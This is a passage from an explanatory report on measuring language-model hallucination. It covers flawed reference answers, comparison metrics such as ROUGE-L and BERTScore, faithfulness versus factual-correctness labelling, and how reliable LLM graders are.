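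Some of the new answers are also open to argument. One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. The contributor asked how often the target accepts a word if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, because the acceptance rule compares two probabilities that are identical in theory. An engineer could still defend the old answer for real hardware, so the contributor should have specified whether the question was about the algorithm or the hardware running it.

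The organisers have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to update as people report errors. In September 2026 they also released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now uses this subset in the evaluation company's main index. HLE-Diamond scores can't be compared with scores on the original exam, which has a different set of questions and more errors.

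### Corrections to a quiz of short facts

Reference answers can be wrong even when the questions need no research. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 4,326 short questions on obscure facts. Each has at least two web pages as sources, found by different people. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) still found enough wrong or doubtful answers that they published a corrected set of 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified*. They first removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, then used models that could search the web to help compare the sources for the remaining 1,218 questions.

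They dropped 101 questions that were ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers, and corrected others where they could. They dropped another 44 because the numbers in the sources differed from the reference answer by more than 5%. The 145 dropped questions made up 12% of those they examined. Some reference dates also had the wrong precision, such as a full date where the question was only about the month and year.

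For many of the remaining numbers, they replaced the single figure with a range. One question was explicitly about the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the reference answer was 2,111,578. Under the old rule, a model that answered 2,111,532, which is 46 fewer, had failed. The new range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

Accepting a range of answers prevents some correct answers from being marked as hallucinations, but it can also let real hallucinations pass. For example, the reference length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour is 105 km, and any answer from 103 to 107 km is accepted. One model answered that the organisers had shortened the race to 103 km because of extreme heat. The grader accepts this because it checks only the direct answer, so it would not detect whether the model had invented the heat.

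Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 when Haas and colleagues removed the disputed questions and introduced the ranges. The model had not changed, so the 4.4-point gain came entirely from the changes to the questions and reference answers.

### How reference errors add up

Suppose that a model answers 4% of questions wrongly and that 5% of the reference answers are wrong. Suppose also that the two kinds of mistake are unrelated and that the model and the reference never make the same one. Their answers then match only when both are right:

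measured error rate = 1 − 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.088, or 8.8%

For 1,000 questions, the results look like this.

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 912 marked right | 48 marked wrong |
| Model wrong | 38 marked wrong | 2 marked wrong |

The test marks 88 of the model's answers as wrong, but only 40 are actually wrong. The other 48 (55%) are false alarms caused by the reference answers.

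The same faulty references would hardly matter with a weaker model. The next table keeps the reference error at 5% and changes only the model.

| True error rate (%) | Measured error rate (%) | Share of wrong marks that are false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 43.0 | 7 |
| 20 | 24.0 | 17 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 31 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 55 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 83 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 100 |

If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model would still appear wrong 5% of the time. A developer who cut a model's true error rate from 4% to 1% would have removed three-quarters of its errors, but the measured rate would fall by only about a third. The same reference set can therefore be good enough for the models of 2024 but too inaccurate for those of 2026.

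The problem also affects references that consist of several statements. K-QA has 1,589 such statements, and the best system contradicted about 31 of them. If 1% of the physicians' statements (about 16) were wrong, a model that got those 16 points right would be marked as making 16 contradictions, about half the best system's total.

Researchers could adjust for reference errors mathematically. If they know that 5% of the references are wrong, they can work backwards from a measured error rate of 8.8% to a true rate of 4%. But this requires a precise estimate of the share of wrong references. If an audit of 200 questions found 10 wrong references, the estimate would also be 5%, but its 95% confidence interval would be roughly 3% to 9%, so the model's true error rate could be anywhere between 0 and 6%. It is usually better to correct the references themselves.

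### When the model and the reference share a mistake

So far the model and the reference have made different mistakes. If they make the same one, the answers match and the grader passes a false answer. In the extreme case, the model gets 40 of 1,000 questions wrong, and all 40 answers pass because they match wrong references. If 50 references are wrong in total, the model's correct answers to the other 10 questions are marked wrong. The measured error rate is then 1% instead of the true 4%, and every answer counted as an error is correct.

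Real tests fall between these extremes. Shared mistakes are likely when the expert and the model relied on the same faulty web page or textbook, or when the expert edited a model's draft. They also occur when a published test gets into training data, because a model can memorise its wrong answers.

Wrong reference answers are easiest to catch when several good models agree on a different answer. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a December 2026 study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong official answer, and in 61 cases the models' shared answer was correct.

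This method uses experts efficiently, since they examine only about 1% of the questions. It also shows that when strong models unanimously reject a reference answer, the reference is probably wrong. But the 5,406 questions may contain more than the 63 errors found, because nobody would have had a reason to check a question on which the models shared the misconception of the person who wrote the official answer. A maintainer should therefore also have experts check a random sample of the questions on which the models and the reference agree.

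### Questions on which experts disagree

Some questions have no single right answer. A patient's first description of symptoms may fit several diagnoses, though more information would often show which is correct. In other cases the evidence is weak, or committees in different countries have studied the same trials and recommended different treatments.

Policy questions are also difficult because they mix facts with values. Two researchers may agree on how many people a voter ID rule turns away and how much fraud it prevents, but disagree about whether the rule is worth having. If the reference answer treats one opinion as correct, the test will count the other as a hallucination.

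One remedy is to write several reference answers and accept a match with any of them. This keeps every question in the test but makes the test more lenient, because each extra answer gives a false reply another chance to match. A model can also combine parts of two acceptable answers into a bad one, as with the two blood-pressure drugs in K-QA's guidelines.

A panel can instead discuss the question until its members agree. In the health subset of Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers' multi-reviewer procedure left 18% of questions in dispute, compared with 25% when one dissenter was enough to make a question disputed, so discussion settled about 7 questions in every 100. Using a panel takes a lot of expert time. With the physician time spent writing K-QA's 201 answers, three physicians answering each question independently could have covered only 67 questions. A panel may also agree because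 one member is senior or stubborn, and readers of the finished reference answer would not know that anyone had objected.

HLE-Verified keeps its 689 uncertain questions in the published data, with labels for the source of the uncertainty and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. A score that covers only the settled questions leaves out 28% of the exam and gives too little weight to the subjects in which a reference answer is hardest to write. When a mathematics or biology question failed the first check, experts could nearly always decide whether its reference answer was right. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they were unsure about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers to such questions.

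Dropping disputed questions is the easiest remedy, and it leaves a test in which each question has one defensible answer. Haas and colleagues removed the 12% of questions mentioned above for this reason. This matters little for trivia, but in medicine or law it removes the questions on which a model may present a disputed view as settled fact. Readers of the final hallucination rate won't notice unless the researchers report what they removed.

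Recording dissent seems the best default, because researchers can exclude a labelled question later but can't recover a deleted one. The expert can also include the disagreement in the reference answer as a separate statement, such as "specialists disagree about whether this treatment helps older patients". A model then gets credit if it describes the disagreement and contradicts the reference if it presents the matter as settled.

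### Answers that depend on the date and the place

A reference answer can be correct and undisputed when an expert writes it but wrong by the time a model takes the test. This matters a great deal for a benchmark that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* says the charity started it after a trial earlier in 2026 in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims.

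The first report came out in October 2026. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers and data scientists put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team wrote its own benchmark answers and marked the chatbots' responses by hand on five criteria:

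- Factuality means that the claims are accurate and verifiable, that the response avoids hallucination, and that it represents the evidence correctly.
- Transparency covers good sources, admitted uncertainty and limits, and a clear line between fact and opinion.
- Timeliness means that the information is current, and that the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
- Consistency requires materially the same answer on different days and when the wording of the question changes.
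- Civic responsibility means that answers on democratically important subjects are balanced, don't amplify misinformation and help people to take part in public life.

The chatbots answered many questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or failed to recognise that a policy or figure had changed. Full Fact warns that such errors have real consequences when they concern people's rights or entitlements.

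Several models also mishandled rules that differ among England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They gave one broad answer without the necessary caveats, so a rule from one part of the UK appeared to apply everywhere. The fact-checkers found that the models were inconsistent in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. In a few cases the answers themselves were inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

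Asking the same questions every day can show whether a chatbot's answers change from one day to the next, which a test that asks each question once can't. Asking 22 questions a day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot. Because those answers cover only 22 subjects, they are good evidence about consistency but much weaker evidence about how often chatbots are wrong in general.

Scoring factuality and timeliness separately is also useful, because outdated content and invented content need different fixes, as in Bang and colleagues' examples of the Olympics and the bookstore.

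The reference answers need the same attention to dates. If a benefit rate rises in April and the reference still has the old figure in May, a chatbot that searches the web and finds the new figure will be marked wrong, while one that gives the old figure from its training data will be marked right. If 2% of the facts in a test changed each year, about 6% of the answers in a set that was fully correct at the start would be out of date after three years, which is more than the 5% in the example above.

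Putting a date in the question helps keep the reference answer from going out of date. SimpleQA Verified contains a question about the number of UN Volunteers in 2019, and the answer should stay the same however long the test is used. But people often need to know the current rules, and a test with only fixed dates would be a poor measure of whether a chatbot can tell them. For current questions, experts should record when they last confirmed each statement and check it again before every new round. If a rule changes during a ten-week test, the reference needs two versions, one for answers given before the change and one for those given after.

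A reference answer that doesn't say where it applies can distort a score just as badly. Most working-age adults in England pay for National Health Service prescriptions, while prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Suppose the question is whether patients have to pay, with no country named, and an expert in London writes a reference answer that gives only the English rule. A model that replies "most adults pay" matches the reference and gets full marks, though it would mislead readers in Glasgow or Cardiff. A model that correctly explains all four systems adds three claims that aren't in the reference, and a grader who requires the reference to support every claim would mark them as hallucinations.

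The expert can prevent this by naming England in the question or by covering all four nations in the reference, with a separate statement for each. Naming England makes the answer easier to score, but covering all four nations better matches the questions people ask, since a patient in Cardiff is unlikely to mention Wales. Covering all four is also the only option that can expose the overgeneralisation Full Fact found.

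## Comparing a model's answer with the reference

Even when the reference answer is correct and up to date, a grader needs a rule for deciding whether a model's answer agrees with it. Some rules count the words the two texts share, some compare the words' meanings, and others test whether one text follows from the other. Researchers can also have a language model judge the agreement, but they then have to write a rule into its instructions.

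### Counting shared words

The usual measure of word overlap is ROUGE-L. Chin-Yew Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, proposed it for scoring machine-written summaries against human ones, because marking them by hand on a large scale would have taken more than 3,000 hours. It depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. For a reference of m words and an answer of n words:

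recall = LCS / m

precision = LCS / n

ROUGE-L = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision) = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

In the scurvy example, one of the expert's statements could read "The human body cannot make vitamin C". Suppose a model writes "The human body can make vitamin C". Each sentence has seven words, and six of them match in order, so the score is 12/14, or 0.86. The one changed word reverses the meaning but lowers the score by only 0.14. If the model had written "Humans are unable to synthesise ascorbic acid", it would have been right but scored 0, because the sentences have no words in common.

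Lin's paper contains a similar case. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5 despite reversing the meaning. That was acceptable for Lin's purpose, which was to rank summaries, because "police kill the gunman" scores higher, at 0.75. Testing for hallucination requires a yes-or-no verdict, so researchers choose a cut-off and treat every answer below it as hallucinated. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in using 0.3, so "the gunman kill police" would pass.

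The formula also penalises long answers, even correct ones, which was the most frequent error that Janiak and colleagues found in ROUGE-L. In one of their examples, the question was when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference answer was "1813". A model replied that "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". The reply has 12 words and shares one with the reference, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, and fails at a cut-off of 0.3. With a one-word reference, every answer of six words or more fails at that cut-off, however accurate it is. By contrast, a model that gave "23 episodes" for a television season with 24 scored 0.5, because the word "episodes" matched the reference.

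One remedy is to use recall alone, as Lin did in the original evaluations, so that extra words don't lower the score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures with human verdicts on 450 answers, each judged by four annotators. Recall with a cut-off of 1, which requires the answer to contain every word of the reference in order, agreed with the human verdicts better than most of the other overlap and similarity measures. But a model can pass this test by listing several answers, as long as one of them is right.

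### Comparing the meanings of words

BERTScore was meant to solve the problem of paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, point out that, for the reference "people like foreign cars", older measures prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in that sentence. It then finds the closest match for each word in the other text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction:

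recall = average similarity of each reference word to its closest match in the answer

precision = average similarity of each answer word to its closest match in the reference

BERTScore = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

This gives credit for "imported" in place of "foreign", but a single decisive word barely changes the score because the score is an average. Suppose six words in the two sentences about vitamin C match with a similarity of 0.98, and "cannot" matches "can" at 0.80. Recall is then (6 × 0.98 + 0.80) / 7, or 0.95. A wrong date or name in a long sentence also lowers the score only slightly.

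The scores are also hard to interpret. In theory they run from −1 to 1, but in practice they fall in a narrow band. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the average score for a million pairs of random sentences and rescale the scores so that this average becomes zero. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change the order of the answers, so a false answer that scored above a true one still does. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on translations and image captions from 363 systems. A translation or caption is meant to say roughly the same thing as the reference, but a false answer to a factual question often does that too.

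### Entailment models

An entailment model is a program trained on pairs of texts to classify whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. In principle, it can distinguish "can" from "cannot", because its training examples include pairs that share most of their words but contradict each other.

*TRUE* (2022) compared 12 automatic measures on 11 collections of text, including summaries, dialogue and claims for fact-checking, that people had checked for consistency with a source. Large entailment models were among the best performers, along with programs that generate questions from a text and check whether the source gives the same answers. *TRUE* judges a text only by its source, so a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts counts as inconsistent, even if it is true. The paper's reason is that judgments about what is true in the world depend on what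 the judge knows and believes, while anyone can check a text against a source.

That standard suits a summary better than an answer to a question, because an answer can legitimately go beyond the reference. The direction of the comparison also matters. K-QA's grader checks whether the model's answer supports each reference statement. An entailment model in the *TRUE* style checks whether the reference supports the model's answer, so anything the model adds counts against it.

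### Two definitions of a hallucinated answer

In the University of Helsinki study *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) argue that many tests mix up two criteria. Let R be the reference, a the model's answer and c a claim in that answer. ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬c is the negation of c.

Faithfulness: a is hallucinated if, for at least one claim c in a, R ⊭ c

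Factual correctness: a is hallucinated if, for at least one claim c in a, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific and false

A specific claim is one that somebody could check, such as a date, a name or a number. A claim fails on faithfulness if the reference does not support it. It fails on factual correctness only if it conflicts with the reference or can be shown to be false, so a claim that the reference does not mention can still pass.

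Applied to the scurvy answer, claim by claim, the criteria give these results. Item (c) is missing because an omission makes no claim.

| | Claim | Relation to the reference | In the world | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Lack of vitamin C causes scurvy | Entailment | True | Passes | Passes |
| (b) | The body can make vitamin C | Contradiction | False | Fails | Fails |
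| (d) | James Lind tested oranges and lemons in 1747 | Neutral | True | Fails | Passes |
| (e) | A 2014 trial by Harland and Voss | Neutral | False | Fails | Fails |

The criteria differ only on (d), the true addition. The answer as a whole counts as hallucinated under either criterion because of (b). If the model had written only (a) and (d), the answer would have been entirely true but would still count as hallucinated under faithfulness.

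The detail about James Lind is factually correct, while the trial is invented. A grader who has only the reference would miss the invented trial because they can apply only the first half of the definition.

Either criterion can be appropriate. If a hospital wants a chatbot to answer only from its own leaflets, a true fact from elsewhere is an error, so faithfulness is the right test. The problem is using a faithfulness rule to measure how often a model states falsehoods. Valjakka and colleagues reviewed how several well-known studies had labelled answers and found that most rules compared the answer only with the reference.

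### Testing the rules on 900 answers

To find out how much this matters, Valjakka and colleagues needed answers that people had judged. They drew 300 questions from three public sets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from more than one source) and TruthfulQA (questions built around common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered all 300.

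One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, first comparing each with the reference, then checking Wikipedia or searching the web if the reference did not settle a specific claim. An answer of "Paris, founded in 1887" to a question about the capital of France counted as hallucinated because of the date, while "I am not sure" did not. A second annotator independently labelled 300 answers. The two agreed on 271 (90.3%), with a kappa of 0.808. Agreement was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 0.690.

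The main annotator judged 401 answers hallucinated and 499 sound. The next table compares these verdicts with those of three automatic rules. For ROUGE-L and BERTScore, the researchers chose the cut-off on two-thirds of each model's answers and tested it on the remaining third, rotating the thirds until they had tested every answer. The third rule counted an answer as sound if the entailment model gave at least a 50% probability that the reference supported it. The kappa values are averages over the three models' answers.

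| Rule | Average kappa | False alarms (of 499 sound answers) | Misses (of 401 hallucinated answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.40 | 63 | 195 |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 146 | 123 |
| Strict entailment | 0.04 | 468 | 6 |

ROUGE-L missed nearly half of the hallucinated answers. It penalises long answers, but the best cut-offs were so low (0.03 to 0.07, about a tenth of the usual values) that long answers could still pass. With a one-word reference and a cut-off of 0.03, any answer of up to 65 words passes if it contains that word. A higher cut-off would have failed most correct answers, while a low one passed most answers that mentioned the right thing, and neither tests whether the rest of the answer is true.

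BERTScore made both kinds of mistake about equally often. Comparing the meanings of words worked no better than counting them when the reference was short and the reply was chatty and much longer.

Strict entailment did worst, wrongly flagging 94% of the sound answers. Lowering the required entailment probability from 50% to 1%, the best setting for all three sets of answers, raised kappa to between 0.22 and 0.40. Part of the problem may be that the model received the reference without the question. "Melbourne" doesn't entail that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, so even a correct sentence with no added detail could fail. Expert answers written as full statements should reduce this problem, though an entailment model would still reject true additions. The result also comes from a single entailment model, which the researchers don't claim is the best available.

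### Changing only the instructions

Valjakka and colleagues then had seven language models grade the same 900 answers. Four were commercial, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and three were small open models. Each model graded the answers with different prompts.

The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim "not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" and barred the grader from using outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt distinguished "absent from reference" from "contradicted by reference" and limited hallucinations to contradictions and false specific details. It also included a series of questions for the grader to work through. In the table, the number before each arrow comes from the faithfulness prompt and the number after it from the factual-correctness prompt.

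| Grader | Average kappa | False alarms (of 499) | Misses (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 → 0.72 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 → 0.72 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 → 0.65 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 → 0.51 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 → 0.33 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

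Changing the prompt made the largest difference when GPT-5.4 graded Mistral's answers, with the questions, answers and references kept the same. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 297 of the 300 answers as hallucinated, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator considered sound, and its agreement with the annotator was barely better than chance (kappa 0.021). The factual-correctness prompt raised kappa to 0.619 and lowered Mistral's measured hallucination rate from 99% to 59%, compared with 51% by the annotator's verdicts.

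On the same answers, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose only from 0.693 to 0.706. Claude was the better grader of factual correctness under a badly chosen prompt, but that prompt had asked for faithfulness. Most of Mistral's replies contained something missing from a short reference, so GPT-5.4 may have followed the instructions more literally, and it might be the better choice for a researcher who did want faithfulness. The study doesn't show whether this is so, because its human labels cover only factual correctness, and the researchers did not identify why the two models behaved so differently. The comparison does show that a strong model won't necessarily apply the standard a researcher has in mind when the prompt asks for a different one.

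The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and more detailed, which could have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini by writing a detailed version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual-correctness prompt. Over all 900 answers, switching from faithfulness to factual correctness raised kappa from 0.41 to 0.71 with the short prompts and from 0.31 to 0.74 with the detailed ones. Adding detail made little difference to the factual-correctness prompt and lowered agreement for the faithfulness prompt, so the criterion accounts for nearly all of the improvement. An even longer factual-correctness prompt, with extra rules for cases such as a reference answer of "unknown", brought no consistent gain.

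With the better prompt, GPT-5.4 raised 305 fewer false alarms but missed 43 more hallucinated answers. A grader that flags nearly everything rarely misses a hallucination, but once additions are allowed, it has to decide which ones are false using only its own knowledge. In a test meant mainly to find fabrications, those misses matter more than the average kappa reflects.

Small models had the most trouble with this. With the factual-correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 260 of the 401 hallucinated answers, and its kappa fell on two of the three sets. Yet it had passed a preliminary check of six simple cases, including a correct answer that added true information. Passing a few easy examples is therefore poor evidence that a grader can apply a rule to real answers.

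### Removing the extra material

If true additions cause the false alarms, removing them should make the false alarms disappear. Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had labelled sound and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each one down to its core. The model could only delete words, so it could not improve an answer by rewriting it. People who could not see the grader's verdicts then checked that the core answer remained, and rejected two of the cuts.

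In the remaining 138 cases, the average length fell from 48 words to 16. For example, a model named *The Catcher in the Rye* as J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, then described its publication date, plot and reputation. The reference contained only the title, so the cut version kept little else.

GPT-5-mini graded both versions with the faithfulness prompt. It marked 73 of the full answers as hallucinated (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). People had judged all these answers sound, so every hallucination it marked was a false alarm. Shortening the answer removed the false alarm in 45 cases and created one in 4.

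This is the study's most direct evidence, because it compares each answer with a shorter version of itself. It also shows that additions are only part of the explanation. Nearly a quarter of the shortened answers still failed, perhaps because the cuts left some additions in place or the grader didn't recognise a paraphrase.

### Limits of the Helsinki study

The main results are based on one person's verdicts. The second annotator's agreement makes those verdicts credible, but the researchers did not resolve the 29 disagreements or record how often the annotators looked beyond the reference. Some of the details the models added were hard to check. For example, both annotators passed an answer that said the ancient Greeks and Romans painted statues with a technique called "flesh-toning", a detail that is not in the reference.

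The references were also very short, often a name or a single sentence. Expert answers in K-QA average 89 words. A reference of that length supports more of what a model might write, so the gap between the criteria should be smaller, by an amount that depends on how long the model's answers are.

The three answering models were small, and their replies were limited to about 100 tokens (words or parts of words), so 258 of the 900 answers broke off mid-text. Graders agreed less with the annotator on these answers. They also agreed less on longer answers, even complete ones. With the factual-correctness prompt, the three best graders disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of those with 96 or more. A current chatbot's reply to a medical question can run to several hundred words, so the kappas in the table may well overstate how closely graders would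 agree with an annotator in tests of such replies.

### When bad labels make a detector look good

Comparison rules also affect research on hallucination detectors, programs that try to spot hallucinated answers without using a reference. Many measure the model's uncertainty. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's words are under the model's own predictions, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers were hallucinated, and they usually determine this by comparing the answers with references.

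Janiak and colleagues tested six detectors with two sets of labels. In the first, an answer counted as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3. For the second, GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the reference and classed it as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals counted as hallucinations. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B generated the answers to about 11,600 questions from three public datasets.

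The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the three sets. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each arrow goes from the result with the overlap labels to the result with GPT-4o-mini's labels. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet detect hallucinations from patterns in the model's internal activity.

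| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 → 0.617 | 0.679 → 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 → 0.520 | 0.678 → 0.544 |
| Answer length alone | 0.790 → 0.643 | 0.908 → 0.644 |

Measuring the length of the answer beat all six detectors with the overlap labels, but ranked in the middle with the better labels. The order of the detectors also changed. For Llama, eRank fell from first to fourth and semantic entropy moved into first.

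Janiak and colleagues report that performance dropped by up to 45.9%. This figure is for perplexity on Mistral's answers to one question set, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. They divided the drop by the new score. Dividing by the old score, which is more usual, gives 31.5%. Both percentages understate the loss, because a detector that guesses scores 0.5. Perplexity's apparent advantage over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

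However, three of the six detectors did slightly or clearly better on Llama's answers with the new labels. Llama's results also changed less when the prompt included five examples of short answers, which makes sense because the length penalty matters less when answers are brief. Overlap labels can therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is, depending on how its scores relate to answer length.

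Santilli and colleagues explain why with a proof. Random mistakes in the labels move every detector's measured AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any of them. If the mistakes depend on something that also affects the detector's scores, such as the length of the answer, the results are biased in a consistent direction. One common detector multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, and because each probability is below 1, the product shrinks with every extra word. A long answer therefore gets a high uncertainty score from the detector and a hallucination label from ROUGE-L, whether or not it is true. Santilli and colleagues also tested detectors with four question sets and four models, and found that the ranking changed with the labelling rule. Simple measures of length came last when language models supplied the labels.

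Janiak and colleagues also demonstrated the effect by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without adding facts. On one question set, the measured AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

The choice of labels changes the error rate too. When Mistral received no example answers, the overlap rule accepted 7.8% of Mistral's replies to questions from real Google searches, while GPT-4o-mini accepted 39.0%. A researcher who treated every rejected reply as a hallucination would report a rate of 92% with the overlap rule and 61% with GPT-4o-mini.

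GPT-4o-mini's labels are better than ROUGE-L's overlap-based labels, but the evidence for how much better is weak. Three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's answers and agreed far more closely with GPT-4o-mini than with ROUGE-L (0.723 against 0.142 on the study's agreement measure). According to the study's appendix, the researchers chose answers on which the two methods disagreed. Yet each method reportedly found 95.7% of the hallucinations, which is impossible if they disagreed on every answer. Without knowing how the sample was selected, we can't tell how well either method would do on ordinary answers.

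The instructions to GPT-4o-mini also didn't cover false details added to a correct answer. One worked example accepts a reply that names the right actor and adds details about the role, which is sensible when the details are true. But the prompt has no instruction to check them, so a correct answer with an invented study attached would probably have passed.

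## How reliable the graders are

Language models do most of the marking in current tests because they can compare thousands of answers with a reference at little cost. Their mistakes affect the published hallucination rate. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines treat the grader's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining the results of several prompts, without modelling how often the grader is wrong. Researchers can estimate the grader's error rate by having people mark a sample of the same answers, though people make mistakes too.

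### What the grader sees and returns

A grader's prompt usually contains the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and a rule for comparing them. The simplest output is a single character. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compare answers about South Korean fire-safety law with official answers from the National Fire Agency. It had to return 1 if an answer was factually correct and comprehensive enough relative to the official one, and 0 otherwise, with no explanation. A 0 can therefore mean that an answer is false or only incomplete, and the output doesn't show which.

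*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, uses a more detailed format, with 30 yes-or-no criteria written by physicians for each case. The grader sees the case, the model's answer and one criterion, and returns "true" or "false" with a short reason. This takes 30 verdicts per answer instead of one, but anyone who doubts a score can see which verdicts produced it. If the grader's output is unreadable, the criterion counts as unmet. A test for hallucination would need to handle such failures separately, because a formatting fault in the grader could otherwise be mistaken for an error by the model.

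Other graders choose between two answers. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026) gives the grader a legal question, a verified reference and two models' answers, and the grader picks the more accurate answer or declares a tie. It runs each comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, because graders can favour an answer for its position. This format can rank two models, but it can't give a hallucination rate, since the winning answer may still be false.

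The prompt also has to specify what the grader should do when it disagrees with the expert. *Inject or Navigate?* has the grader treat the reference as authoritative, and the prompt in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a test on the EU's AI Act, forbids the grader to question the criteria. This stops the grader from replacing the expert's judgment with its own, but it also makes the grader apply criteria it recognises as wrong. It would be better to let the grader record its objection in a separate field without changing the verdict. The MMLU study found dozens of wrong official answers through this kind of disagreement.

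### Checking the grader against people

To validate a grader, researchers have people mark a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, then measure the agreement. *FACTUM* (2026), a study of hallucinated citations, is typical. Two people independently checked 100 randomly chosen judgments by its grader, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, 50 for each of the two models under test. Kappa was 0.71 between the two people and averaged 0.68 between the grader and the people. K-QA's grader likewise agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

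The average of 0.68 combines 0.64 for one model and 0.71 for the other. With only 50 judgments each, and assuming both verdicts are about equally common, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.2 on either side of each figure, so the grader might be equally good on both models or clearly worse on one. Small samples are even less informative when hallucinations are rare. If a model hallucinates in 3% of its answers, a random sample of 100 contains about three hallucinated answers, too few to estimate how many the grader misses. Researchers can collect more hallucinated answers by sampling heavily from those the grader flagged, then weighting the results to match the full set.

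*FACTUM* also reports that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, altered fewer than 1.5% of the labels. This is a useful check for instability, but a grader can repeat a wrong verdict every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared the scores with those of nine people.

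| Grader | Identical score all three times (%) | Correlation with people | Average excess over people's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.3 | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3 | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The people's scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the low figures. The answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and the graders were small and had no reference answer. We can conclude little about current leading models from these results, but they show that a grader can give almost identical scores each time it grades the same answers and still be a poor substitute for people.

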